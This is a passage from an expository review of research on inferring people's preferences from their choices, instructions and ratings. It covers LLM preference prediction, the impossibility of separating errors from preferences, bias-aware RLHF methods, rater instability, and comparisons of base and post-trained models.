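The design probably favoured choices, though. Of the seven easy and hard pairs in the second round, two were old pairs with the stakes multiplied by ten and five were slight variations on old ones. An agent that had seen the earlier choices could do fairly well on these by finding the most similar pair and repeating the answer. The six pairs that tested for violations had new probabilities and no certain payments, and choices still did better than instructions, 70% to 66%, so copying can't fully explain the result.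 But the experiment did not test situations that look nothing like the earlier ones, where an instruction such as "never gamble with the rent" can still apply.

Claude received the choices in its prompt, and its parameters did not change, whereas Centaur learned from choices through training. The experiment is therefore evidence for showing an already trained assistant its user's past choices, but it does not establish whether developers should train models on such records.

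### Why the instructions did worse

Ellis and Huang think people struggle to put their preferences into words. To test this, they gave Claude each person's 13 choices and asked it to write the instructions for them. An agent that followed Claude's instructions did about as well as the one that saw the choices, so text can convey the information in the choices. Claude's instructions were much longer, averaging 1,546 characters compared with 239 for the human ones. "Highest" and "chance" were five times as frequent in the human instructions, while "expected" and "value" were seven times as frequent in Claude's.

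Another possible explanation is that people described what they wanted the agent to do, which may differ from what they do themselves. They had a reason to, since the agent might win money for them. Claude wrote its instructions from the record, so they describe what the person did. Suppose someone writes "pick the lottery with the higher average payment" but takes a safer lottery when choosing for themselves. An agent that follows the instruction is marked wrong, although it did exactly what the person asked. Nielsen and Rehbeck found that many people do seem to want rules that they don't follow. Ellis and Huang's test can't separate people who failed to express a preference from people who wanted the agent to choose better than they do.

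*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of similar size for email. Fifty people saw pairs of imaginary emails and chose which one they would rather have AI help with. A rule that weighted the emails' features by what people said mattered to them predicted 57.7% of the choices. A rule based on their behaviour predicted 61.3%, and one that gave every feature equal weight predicted 58.9%.

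People ranked urgency as the most important feature, but it had no correlation with how often they picked an email. The effort of writing the email had a correlation of 0.60. This is weaker evidence that people misjudge what drives their choices than it seems, because they ranked the two features almost equally, with an average rank of 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort. The correlations also rest on only 16 emails, and with so few, a true correlation of nearly 0.5 could easily show up as zero.

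### People who often violate expected utility

The six test pairs in the first round gave each person four opportunities to violate expected utility, counting violations in either direction. A quarter of participants never did so, about half did once or twice, and the rest did three or four times. The more often people violated the theory, the harder they were to predict, especially from their instructions. The regression that Ellis and Huang report implies these rates:

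| Violations in the first round | Predicted from choices | Predicted from instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 77% |
| 4 | 68% | 61% |

Ellis and Huang suggest that people who follow prospect theory have more complicated preferences than people who follow expected utility. Under expected utility, people need to explain only how much different sums are worth to them. Under prospect theory, they also have to explain how they weigh probabilities, which few people could write down. A choice reflects both without any explanation.

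The gap between the two agents widened for these people, so something systematic in their choices was apparently missing from their instructions. Random choice would be a simpler explanation for why they were hard to predict, since somebody who picked lotteries by tossing a coin would show two violations out of four on average, and no agent could predict their choices. But randomness should bring both agents closer to 50% and so narrow the gap.

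It is less clear that Claude learned the violations themselves. When it predicted from choices, it agreed with the expected utility formula 80% of the time, and that formula can produce the common ratio effect only through random error. A version of prospect theory that can produce the effect without such error predicted about as well as the formula. Claude may mainly have learned how cautious each person was.

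An agent scores well by repeating a person's choices, whether or not those choices serve that person, so this result matters for the dispute over errors. Those who want models to reproduce human choices can point out that choice data helped most with the people whose choices depart furthest from textbook theory. Critics who want errors kept out can reply that an agent that copies these people faithfully is the most likely to advise them badly. Both positions fit the data, because participants were never asked whether they stood by the choices that violated the theory.

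### People could not tell which agent suited them

The results varied widely from person to person. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, while the two tied for the other 27%. With only 13 predictions per agent, one lucky guess can break a tie, so the first two shares overstate how many people are really better served by one source.

Most people could not tell which agent would predict them better. Among those for whom the agents differed, 56% picked the better one to act for them, which is not significantly more than chance. People mostly picked the agent they expected to do better, but their expectations were wrong. Those who expected their instructions to work better were actually predicted better by their choices, on average. Those who expected their choices to work better were right on average but greatly overestimated the advantage.

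It isn't obvious which source an agent should follow when instructions and choices conflict. Claude's predictions from the two sources differed on 25% of the choices, and when it had both, it followed the instructions in 67% of those cases. GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang link this gap to differences in post-training, although the two models differ in many other ways. A user who supplies both sources may get different decisions depending on which model they use. Claude's tendency is better when the instructions state what the user wants and the choices show a habit they are trying to break, but worse when the instructions are just badly written.

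### Learning one person's preferences from a few choices

With real people, nobody knows the true preferences behind the choices. Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2024), in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, avoided this problem by simulating investors whose preferences they had set themselves. Each investor splits a budget between two assets. Only one of them will pay out, with equal chances for each. If $x_{\max}$ and $x_{\min}$ are the larger and smaller of the two possible payouts, the investor maximises

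$$U=\frac{1}{2+d}\,u(x_{\max})+\left(1-\frac{1}{2+d}\right)u(x_{\min})$$

The curvature of $u$ sets how risk-averse the investor is, and $d$ measures aversion to disappointment. When $d$ is 0, each outcome gets a weight of one half, as in expected utility theory. When $d$ is 0.9, the worse outcome gets about 66% of the weight.

GPT-5 saw up to 125 of an investor's past decisions and recommended new ones. For a typical investor, five decisions brought its recommendations within 5% of the best ones on average, and 125 brought no further improvement. It learned risk aversion fairly well, but its advice to this investor implied a $d$ of about zero however many decisions it saw, as if the investor followed expected utility theory. Claude and three standard machine-learning methods learned both traits across most of the range, and the three methods kept improving with more data. The past decisions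 therefore contained information that GPT-5 failed to use. An assistant like this could learn that a client is cautious but not why, which matters when the client is buying insurance.

Training can make models better at this kind of inference. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend one of three flights to a simulated user in each of five rounds. After each recommendation, the user revealed which flight they preferred. The ideal assistant begins with 624 possible sets of preferences, all equally likely. After each round it rules out those that don't fit the user's choice, and it recommends the flight with the highest average value under those that remain. This assistant picked the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters, stayed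 at 37%, hardly better than guessing.

Qiu and colleagues then trained copies of Gemma in two ways. One copy learned to give the user's true choice in every round, and reached 61% after five rounds. The other learned to give the ideal assistant's recommendation, even when it was wrong, and reached 76%. This is probably because nobody could work out the true choice in the early rounds, so a model trained on it has to learn answers that the evidence doesn't support. The ideal assistant's guesses depend only on what the user has revealed so far. The second copy also did better at recommending hotels and shopping for real products, which it hadn't been trained on.

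In a follow-up, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) read estimates of the user's preferences from the activations of both copies. The estimates were closer to the ideal in the copy that had learned from the guesses. When they transferred that copy's estimates into the other copy, its recommendations improved, though not to the same level. This suggests that the training taught the model both to form better estimates and to use them better.

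In training data, the same choices can therefore be more useful as evidence of a user's preferences than as answers to copy. But the simulated users never made mistakes. Qiu and colleagues also tested the models with 500 real people, who first rated their preferences for price, duration, stops and departure time and were told to choose accordingly. Their choices matched their ratings only 60% of the time, and both the trained models and the ideal assistant predicted these choices less accurately than those of the simulated users. Some of the mismatch may come from the ratings themselves, because a five-point scale can show that a person strongly prefers both cheap and short flights, but not how many dollars they would pay to save an hour.

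Much longer records help to some extent. Researchers build "digital twins" by giving a model a person's answers to hundreds of questions and asking it to answer new ones as that person would. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes twins based on more than 500 answers each, or about 128,000 characters of text. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that twins built from the same collection of answers were right 71.7% of the time on average. People who answered the same questions twice matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time, so the twins came fairly close to the practical limit. However, the twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects researchers looked for.

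### What a model knows before it sees any choices

Past choices can also be a poor guide to what someone wants. Economists often estimate the value people place on their lives from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) list several problems with this method. People who take such jobs may care less about danger than others do. The jobs differ in ways that the data don't record. Workers have to judge small changes in the risk of death, which people do badly. Weak self-control and inattention also make choices a poor guide, as when someone who thinks life is priceless doesn't fasten a seatbelt.

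Abdel Haq and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by writing 28 short biographies of fictional people, from birth to death, that varied in details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. Participants read two at a time and answered the question "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" Nobody had to judge a probability or resist a temptation. The analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble the adult population of the United States. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs and told it to answer as an adult American. It had no access to the human results, which were unpublished at the time.

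Two people who read the same pair agreed 61% of the time, a correlation of 0.22. The correlation between GPT-5.4 and a person was 0.33 when the model answered immediately and 0.36 when it reasoned first. GPT-5.4's answer is therefore a better predictor of which life a person would pick than another person's answer is.

That doesn't mean that the model knows people better than they know themselves. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time, so another person's answer is a noisy guide. Abdel Haq and colleagues separated this noise from real disagreement with a simple model. If $n_H$ and $n_M$ are the shares of human and model answers that are in effect random, $m$ is the average share of people in the minority, and $\lambda$ is how often the model correctly infers the majority's preference instead of guessing, then

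$$\text{correlation}=(1-n_H)(1-n_M)(1-2m)\,\lambda$$

For GPT-5.4's immediate answers, the first three factors are 0.70, 0.91 and 0.59, which multiply to 0.38. The actual correlation was 0.33, so $\lambda$ is about 86%. With reasoning, $\lambda$ is 92%. Both estimates have margins of error wide enough to include 100%.

GPT-5.4's trade-offs were also roughly similar to people's. Its immediate answers implied giving up 44% more income than people would for a longer life, and 32% less to avoid hardship at work. Reasoning made both estimates less accurate, at 126% and 75% too high, even though it improved the predictions of individual choices. The order of the stories also affected the immediate answers about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction.

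So a model can learn much of what most people want without any special training on choices. Ordinary text contains many judgements about which lives are enviable, and post-training may add more. This would also explain why Claude predicted 65% of lottery choices with no information about the person. The untrained models in Qiu and colleagues' study likewise did much better with real travellers than with simulated ones, apparently because most real travellers want cheap flights. But they did not improve when given more of a traveller's choices.

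This knowledge may include the public's mistakes. Abdel Haq and colleagues say they can't yet tell whether GPT-5.4 has learned people's preferences or biases that look like preferences. They checked the model against what people picked, so a bias it shares with the public would count as agreement.

GPT-5.4's predictions also reflected people in general rather than the individual participant. Giving it a participant's age, sex, marital status and number of children barely changed how well it predicted that person. Adding the person's own ratings of their attitudes to risk, money and a long life raised the correlation from 0.33 to 0.36 when the model answered immediately, but lowered it from 0.36 to 0.33 when the model reasoned first. These details changed the model's answers but didn't bring them closer overall to the person's own.

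Abdel Haq and colleagues did not give GPT-5.4 a participant's other choices, although each person made at least six. Showing it five and asking it to predict the sixth would be a useful test because, unlike many of Ellis and Huang's new lotteries, the sixth pair of lives would not be a close copy of the earlier ones.

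## Can errors be told apart from preferences?

Abdel Haq and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-5.4 had learned what people prefer or biases that look like preferences. Collecting more choices would not have settled it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone does not determine both what a person wants and where they go wrong. Telling the two apart also requires assumptions about people. Researchers have tried several, and each works only as far as it is true of the people who made the choices.

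### Three accounts of one chooser

Suppose one of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents takes 3,000 for sure over an 80% chance of 4,000, and then takes a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000.

Perhaps this person wants as much money as possible on average but misjudges probabilities, treating 80%, 25% and 20% as if they were 60%, 29% and 26%. The 80% chance of 4,000 then seems worth 2,400, less than the sure 3,000. In the second problem, the chance of 4,000 seems worth 1,040 and the chance of 3,000 only 870.

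Or perhaps they judge the odds correctly but would pay 500 for the comfort of knowing what they will get. The sure option is then worth 3,500 to them, more than the gamble's 3,200. Neither option in the second problem is certain, so they take the one that pays more on average, 800 against 750.

A third possibility is that they want as little money as possible, but misjudge the odds as in the first account and always pick the option that looks worst for their goal. The reversed goal and the reversed choice cancel out, so they make the same choices as someone who misjudges the odds in the same way but tries to get as much money as possible.

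An adviser who wanted to help would recommend something different in each case.

| Account | Best option in the first problem | Best option in the second problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wants money, misjudges the odds | 80% chance of 4,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 |
| Values certainty | 3,000 for sure | 20% chance of 4,000 |
| Wants little money, pursues it badly | 3,000 for sure | 25% chance of 3,000 |

The third account is absurd, but the two choices don't rule it out. One more choice could separate the first two accounts in their current form. Suppose the person can take a sure 3,000 or a 90% chance of 4,000. Someone who values certainty at 500 would gamble, because 3,600 is more than 3,500. Someone who treats 90% as about 70%, in line with the other distortions, would take the sure 3,000. But if the person takes the sure 3,000, a defender of the second account can raise the value of certainty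 to 700. Any formula that predicts all of someone's choices can be read in two ways. Its distorted probabilities may be mistakes, or the person may judge the chances correctly and the distortions may describe how much they care about each one. Both readings predict the same choices in every problem, so no choice can show which is right.

### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann, like Gorman and Armstrong, model a person's behaviour π as the result of a goal *R* and a way of pursuing it *p*, which they call the planner, so that *p*(*R*) = π. The observer in their proof knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Every possible goal still fits, because for any *R* some planner produces π whatever the goal is. An AI given only π therefore can't be sure of doing much good. Whatever it does, the person might have a goal for which its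 result falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the goal and the planner. Such a program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself, because applying the planner to the goal reproduces the behaviour. Three silly accounts come close to this minimum:

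- The person wants nothing and just behaves as they do.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always fails.

Each of these accounts needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. A sensible account, with ordinary wants and biases, probably needs more. It has to include the size of every bias, which may depend on the product. Irrelevant numbers, for example, seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The account also has to specify what counts as rational, which people dispute both between and within cultures.

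Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that they are only conjecturing that the sensible account is longer. But even without that conjecture, a preference for short programs can't distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite, because reversing both the goal and the planner in the sensible account adds almost nothing to the program's length. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible account is a single symbol.

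### The missing information

There is a second route to the same conclusion. A goal and a planner together determine behaviour, but behaviour does not determine the goal and the planner, so it takes more information to specify the pair than to specify the behaviour. If *H* is an observer's uncertainty in bits, then

$$H(p,R)=H(\pi)+H(p,R\mid\pi)$$

The last term is the uncertainty that remains when the observer knows everything the person would do. If the three accounts of the gambler were equally likely and each fitted all of the person's behaviour, this uncertainty would be log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. More choice data couldn't reduce it, because the observer already knows every choice.

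One objection is that most human behaviour is irrelevant detail, so a rough model of someone's wants and biases might be much shorter than a full record of what they do. This is true if the observer accepts a rough fit, but the reversed account fits equally well, so the observer still needs outside information to reject it.

An observer can ask people whether a choice was a mistake, but speech is behaviour too. When somebody says "I misread the odds", the observer has to assume that the statement is a better guide to their preferences than the choice. That's usually reasonable, though in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment people left nearly half of their contradictions about the independence axiom unresolved even after seeing them.

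Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking inside the mind. In their example, Alice holds a full house at poker and has to decide whether to call Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may have guessed from his confidence that he holds four tens and want to flatter him by letting him win. She calls either way. Someone who could read her reasoning might see whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob's manner, but they would need to know which parts of her brain represent each.

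People nevertheless judge each other's aims and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. A language model may have learned many of these assumptions from text, where people often describe what others were trying to do and how they went wrong. A developer might then need to add only a short instruction, such as to treat the findings of psychology as roughly true. This instruction is still an assumption, but it is much easier to write down than a complete theory of human error.

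### Assuming that errors are random

Researchers usually model people's choices with the softmax rule and then use Bayes' rule to infer their values. The softmax rule assumes that people choose better options more often and that their mistakes are random. It therefore rules out a person who wants to be poor but systematically picks options that work against that goal.

Softmax handles systematic errors badly. Suppose our gambler values money in proportion to its amount but misreads 80% as 60%, and so keeps taking a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000. An observer who uses softmax will become more and more certain that 3,000 is worth more than four fifths as much as 4,000 to the gambler, when it is worth three quarters as much.

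Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the effect of this mistake with simulated choosers, since nobody knows the true goals of real people. They built 20 small random worlds, each with 64 possible goals, and gave the choosers various biases, such as short-sightedness and optimism. An observer watched up to 30 steps and estimated the goal. When the observer treated a biased chooser as merely noisy, its estimate was sometimes worse than its initial guess. Assuming the right type of bias helped considerably, even when the assumed strength was wrong.

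A biased chooser could reveal more than a perfectly rational one, provided the observer knew the bias. A rational driver might merge in the same way whether or not they liked speed. A short-sighted driver would start to overtake if they liked speed and stay in lane if they didn't, so an observer who knew they were short-sighted could infer their preference. In the random worlds, nearly every bias that Chan and colleagues tried had some setting that made the chooser more informative than a rational one. The exception was a bias modelled on prospect theory's treatment of gains and losses. It was the closest to the behaviour of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents, although it left out the distortion of probabilities.

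### Learning the errors from examples

A developer could list the known biases and build each one into the model of the chooser, but the list may leave out an important one. Assuming the wrong bias can also cause harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. If an AI assumed instead that the student was impatient, it might infer that they enjoy long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that they could write it again.

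Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and noted that this is already a strong assumption because people may use different shortcuts in different areas. It also isn't sufficient, since someone could pursue the opposite goal badly in every task. So they also assumed either that people are close to optimal or that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

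Tasks with known goals can provide labelled examples of error. If an experimenter pays people to collect as many points as possible, and they keep turning down gambles that would earn more points on average, the experimenter can count this as misjudgement and look for it when the same people choose for themselves. The method assumes that people adopt the goal they are paid to pursue, and that they make the same errors with savings or health as they do with points. The labels also depend on human judgement, because someone has to choose the goal.

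The experiments used simulated agents that moved around a grid, with a neural network as the planner. Learning the planner sometimes gave better estimates of the goals than assuming the wrong bias did, but the network's imprecise planning lost far more accuracy than the learning gained. An exact model of a slightly wrong kind of rationality did better. Neural networks have improved a lot since 2019, so the imprecision may matter less now, but the method still needs labelled goals. If it succeeded, it would also give the AI a detailed record of people's weaknesses, which Gorman and Armstrong consider dangerous.

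### Errors as the cost of thinking

Resource rationality offers a general theory of errors in place of a list. It treats many of them as the result of using limited time, attention and memory sensibly. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* describes the approach as including the cost of thinking in the utility function. One way to write this is

$$d^*=\arg\max_d\;\bigl(\mathbb{E}[U(d)]-C(d)\bigr)$$

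where *d* is a way of deciding, *U*(*d*) is how good its results are for the person and *C*(*d*) is how much effort it takes.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, recommend inferring what people want by assuming that they plan in ways that make sense for a creature with limited resources. This approach can explain habits, for instance, as a way to avoid planning everything afresh when time is short. It also suggests new kinds of error for researchers to look for. An AI that used it would give more weight to decisions people made after long thought. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it "may avoid" the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, because it limits the range of possible planners.

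It gives a test for the gambler. Taking any good sure thing is a rule that needs almost no effort, but in the first problem it costs 200 on average. The rule is sensible if avoiding the effort of working out the odds is worth more than that. Somebody who follows it to save effort should switch to the gamble when another person does the arithmetic, but somebody who values certainty should not. Higher real stakes should also make thinking worthwhile, and Blavatskyy and colleagues found the common ratio effect less often as real payoffs grew, though larger sums can also change attitudes to risk. Ellis and Huang's experiment showed participants the average payment of every lottery, and about three quarters of them still violated expected utility at least once. Some of those violations may have been random, but the effort of multiplication can hardly be the main explanation.

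Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered this remedy and doubted it. Some choices make sense only in the environment where humans evolved, and calling them rational assumes that people want roughly what evolution favoured, which they plainly don't. This objection applies less to the version that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer, because it starts from the person's own goals. However, nobody can directly observe how much effort thinking takes. If an AI can assume any amount of effort, it can interpret almost any choice as rational, so researchers need an independent measure, such as response times or the effect of offering a calculator.

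### Giving less weight to labels that look biased

Some recent work applies these ideas to preference labels. Reward models usually rest on the softmax rule and use the same β for every comparison, as if raters were always equally reliable. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, gave each label its own β. A language model acting as a judge estimated the probability *D* that a bias had influenced the rater's choice, and the researchers set

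$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}}$$

where θ is the level of suspicion at which a label loses half its weight, and *k* sets how abruptly the weight falls. As an illustration, take θ as 0.5 and *k* as 10. A label that the judge thinks 90% likely to be biased then gets a β of 0.02, and one that it thinks 10% likely gets 0.98. If three raters fall for a bias and one doesn't, the three suspect labels initially pull on the scores with a combined strength of about 0.05, against 0.98 for the fourth.

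The judge assesses the answer a rater chose, not how likely the question is to mislead people. This matters for questions such as the Linda problem, which describes a philosophy graduate who took part in demonstrations. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. A rater who gets this right keeps full weight, whereas a method that distrusted all answers to tricky questions would discard the most useful labels.

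Horter and colleagues simulated biased raters instead of collecting labels from real ones. They took test questions covering 29 biases, paired the least biased answer to each with the most biased one, and had the simulated raters usually prefer the biased answer. They then used the resulting reward model to train a model with 7 billion parameters, which had given the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before this training.

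| Biased labels for each unbiased one | Unbiased answers, same β for all labels | Unbiased answers, β adjusted for each label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Changing the fixed β made no real difference, which makes sense because a shared β weights every label equally, so the majority wins whatever β is. The adjusted method also beat the fixed one on a much smaller dataset, where it scored 8.3 points above the untrained model. That test had only 21 questions, so the result could have been chance.

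The improvement depended heavily on how well the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, the model gained over 80 points compared with training on a fixed β. For the four it recognised less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The judge also needed 20 labelled examples for each bias, because without them it picked the wrong answer as the biased one for certain biases.

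This shows that a developer who can recognise errors can stop a reward model from learning them, but it doesn't help much with deciding what counts as an error. The researchers treat an answer to each question in these datasets as correct, and assume that raters would prefer it if they thought clearly. Few people would object to that for the Linda problem. But a judge that treated a preference for certainty as a bias would discount the label of someone who takes the sure 3,000 because they value certainty. Horter and colleagues recognise the danger of paternalism, and reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running experiments have found people to be less rational. This reply is more convincing for mistakes in logic than for attitudes to risk, where Herweg and colleagues found that many violations were intentional.

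### Changing how people are asked

Researchers can try to get people to answer as the formula assumes, instead of fitting the formula to people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a simple driving game. A vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules and compared pairs of short routes.

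There are at least two sensible ways to compare routes: by the points scored along each one, or by how far each departs from the best possible play. A route that picks up a coin while heading away from the destination may score more points but depart further from the best play. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery ticket, where winning is better than losing but buying the ticket was a poor decision either way. If a rater judges decisions but the algorithm is built on the assumption that raters add up points, it will infer the wrong preferences, even though the rater made no error.

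The researchers tried three ways to get people to judge routes by one method or the other. Showing the relevant number beside each route worked for both methods (about 40 people per group), as did training people to calculate it (10 per group). The third way was to reword the question (nine per group). Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly towards adding up points, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. When people trained in one game and then judged routes in another, only the points method carried over, possibly because judging the quality of play was more tiring.

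In most cases, the goals that an algorithm learned from the answers led to better play. The exception was the group that trained to add up points and judged routes in the same game. The experiments were small, and all the participants knew the goal of the game because the researchers had taught it.

The equivalent for Kahneman and Tversky's problems would be to print the expected value beside each option or to ask "Which option pays more on average?" More people would probably take the gamble, and a simple formula would fit the answers better. But while this would correct people who misjudge the odds, it would also hide the preference of people who value certainty, and the two groups' labels would look the same. Rewording is safest when everyone agrees on the goal and the only uncertainty is how raters interpret the question.

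### Treating the distortion as part of what people want

KTO and the humanline method take nearly the opposite approach to Horter and colleagues. Both build parts of prospect theory into the training formula and train the model to maximise the value people perceive in its answers, even where that perception is distorted.

Ethayarajh and colleagues left decision weights out of KTO because people never see the full range of answers a model might give. Loss aversion also plays a smaller role in KTO than in Tversky and Kahneman's data, where the median person weighed losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. KTO weighs them equally by default, and it generally worked best when gains counted as much as losses or up to one and a half times as much.

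The curve in the value function matters more. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced it with a straight line, a model's score on one set of reasoning problems fell from 52.6 to 6.1. One reason may be that the curve flattens at the extremes, so training largely ignores examples whose labels conflict strongly with the model's predictions. Many of those labels may be wrong. If so, KTO works partly because it tolerates mislabeled data, which a formula with no connection to psychology could also do.

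For humanline's distortion of probabilities, Liu and colleagues start from a standard formula,

$$\Omega(a)=\frac{a^{\gamma}}{\bigl(a^{\gamma}+(1-a)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

where *a* is the true probability of doing at least that well, and γ is 1 for somebody with no distortion. With γ at 0.6, it turns 80%, 25% and 20% into about 60%, 29% and 26%, the figures used for the gambler who misjudges the odds.

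Humanline implements this through two changes to training methods that compare the model with a reference copy of itself. It regularly updates the copy to a recent version of the model, and it limits each token's probability to between about 0.22 and 4.5 times the reference value. Engineers had added a similar limit to existing methods for stability, and Liu and colleagues prove that this limit is a special case of a sampling procedure based on the human distortion.

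The proof is interesting, but the experiments are weak evidence that human perception explains the results. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference copy, although the limit was needed to close the remaining gap. The method also let a model learn mathematics from data collected 64 times less often without losing accuracy, even though the correctness of a sum doesn't depend on how people perceive it. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because models reason in human language. They acknowledge that they did not test their assumption that people distort the probabilities of a model's answers as they distort those of money gambles.

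Neither method separates a particular person's errors from their preferences. Both apply one curve to everybody and count its distortions as part of what satisfies people. That might be right for someone who values certainty, but if someone misreads 80% as 60%, it would build that mistake into the definition of a good answer.

### Whether raters know what they chose

All these methods assume that raters already have preferences to recover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people often construct a preference when they need one, by weighing reasons that may not be comparable. Someone choosing between a poor democracy and a rich country without political freedom may have no settled ranking of the two. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly raters hold their judgements of chatbot answers.

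Fifty people recruited online read pairs of answers, picked the better one in each pair, and explained their choice on the next page. Four times per person, that page showed the answer they had rejected under a heading that said they had selected it. The answer they had picked was no longer visible. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The next page showed an answer that confused Lucifer with a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

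The 91% figure does not measure how many labels are wrong, because the participants had already made their choices and an ordinary labelling system would have recorded them correctly. Someone who overlooks a swap may have forgotten which text they picked, or trusted the page, and might still pick the same text if they saw the pair again. Some explanations matched the original choice instead of the text on the page, and a few participants described swaps afterwards that they had not reported at the time. The experiment is better evidence that raters' explanations are unreliable, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use them to separate errors from preferences.

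Participants also agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%. This is a more direct sign that the labels are unstable, although some of the disagreement may come from real differences in taste.

Wu then reversed some labels in a public dataset and trained reward models on it. For a model with 86 million parameters, reversing 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. A model with 2 billion parameters could tolerate 33%. The usual measure, how often the reward model ranks a pair correctly, barely changed at first, falling by less than one percentage point with 10% of the labels reversed. Reversals did far more harm on pairs that were close to begin with, which are presumably the pairs on which raters' preferences are least settled.

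Replacing raters with language models does not reliably solve this. When Wu told 15 models that they had picked the answer they had in fact rejected, nine almost always objected. But some seemed to catch the error by checking their earlier explanation. When DeepSeek-R1 had given only its choice, it accepted the false claim 52% of the time, compared with 1.5% when it had also given reasons. This is a reason for caution about methods that use a model to decide which human labels to trust.

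A better test of raters would present the same pairs again some days later, without mentioning the first choice. If people repeated their original choices despite not noticing a swap, they would have stable preferences and poor memories. But earlier experiments that Wu cites suggest that a swap can change people's preferences. Swapping people's choices between faces influenced which face they chose later, and people who unknowingly defended reversed political answers changed how they intended to vote. In such cases, asking people to explain a choice can change the preference that the explanation was meant to reveal.

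## Does preference training move models away from human choices?

Two studies from 2026 compared how well base models and their post-trained versions predict people's choices. Binz and colleagues, in the study that introduced Psych-201, found that the post-trained models predicted worse. Shapira and colleagues found the same for games with several rounds, but found that post-trained models predicted better for lotteries and games played once. Neither study isolates the effect of preference tuning, which is usually only one of several steps between a base model and a finished one.

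### The Psych-201 comparison

Binz and colleagues built Psych-201 by inviting researchers on social media to contribute data from their own experiments, then checking the submissions for obvious mistakes. The dataset extends Psych-101 and contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants, about 125 each. The new tasks include lotteries, economic games, moral dilemmas, grammar judgements and spotting phishing emails. As in Psych-101, each transcript covers one person's whole session.

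The main comparison covered three families of open models (Qwen, Llama and Olmo) and used average negative log-likelihood on held-out participants. For each experiment, Binz and colleagues measured the gap between a base model and its post-trained version with Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the scores. If the base model averaged 0.60, the post-trained one averaged 0.70 and the standard deviation was 0.50, *d* would be 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

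Post-trained models were worse than base models at predicting people in all three model families, at every size and after every kind of post-training, including instruction-tuning, reasoning training and training to handle images. The average effects were small but consistent. Newer generations of Qwen base models predicted people better, but the gap between base and post-trained versions widened.

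Given the result for reasoning models, raters' tastes are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because reasoning training mostly rewards correct answers, whether or not raters like them. Those tastes could still contribute, since developers often combine several kinds of post-training in one model.

Binz and colleagues also gave models personal information about the participant, but this did not improve predictions of that individual's choices, possibly because a transcript soon provides more information about a person than a description does.

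Prompt format does not explain the gap between post-trained and base models. Chat models are normally prompted with a template, a fixed layout that separates the user's words from the assistant's. The post-trained models predicted people's choices better without their template, and the main results use that format. They still predicted less accurately than the base models.

### Base and tuned models in repeated games

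Shapira and colleagues tested 120 pairs of open models on 10,050 decisions that people had made in four types of game. Each pair consisted of a base model and a tuned version from the same developer.

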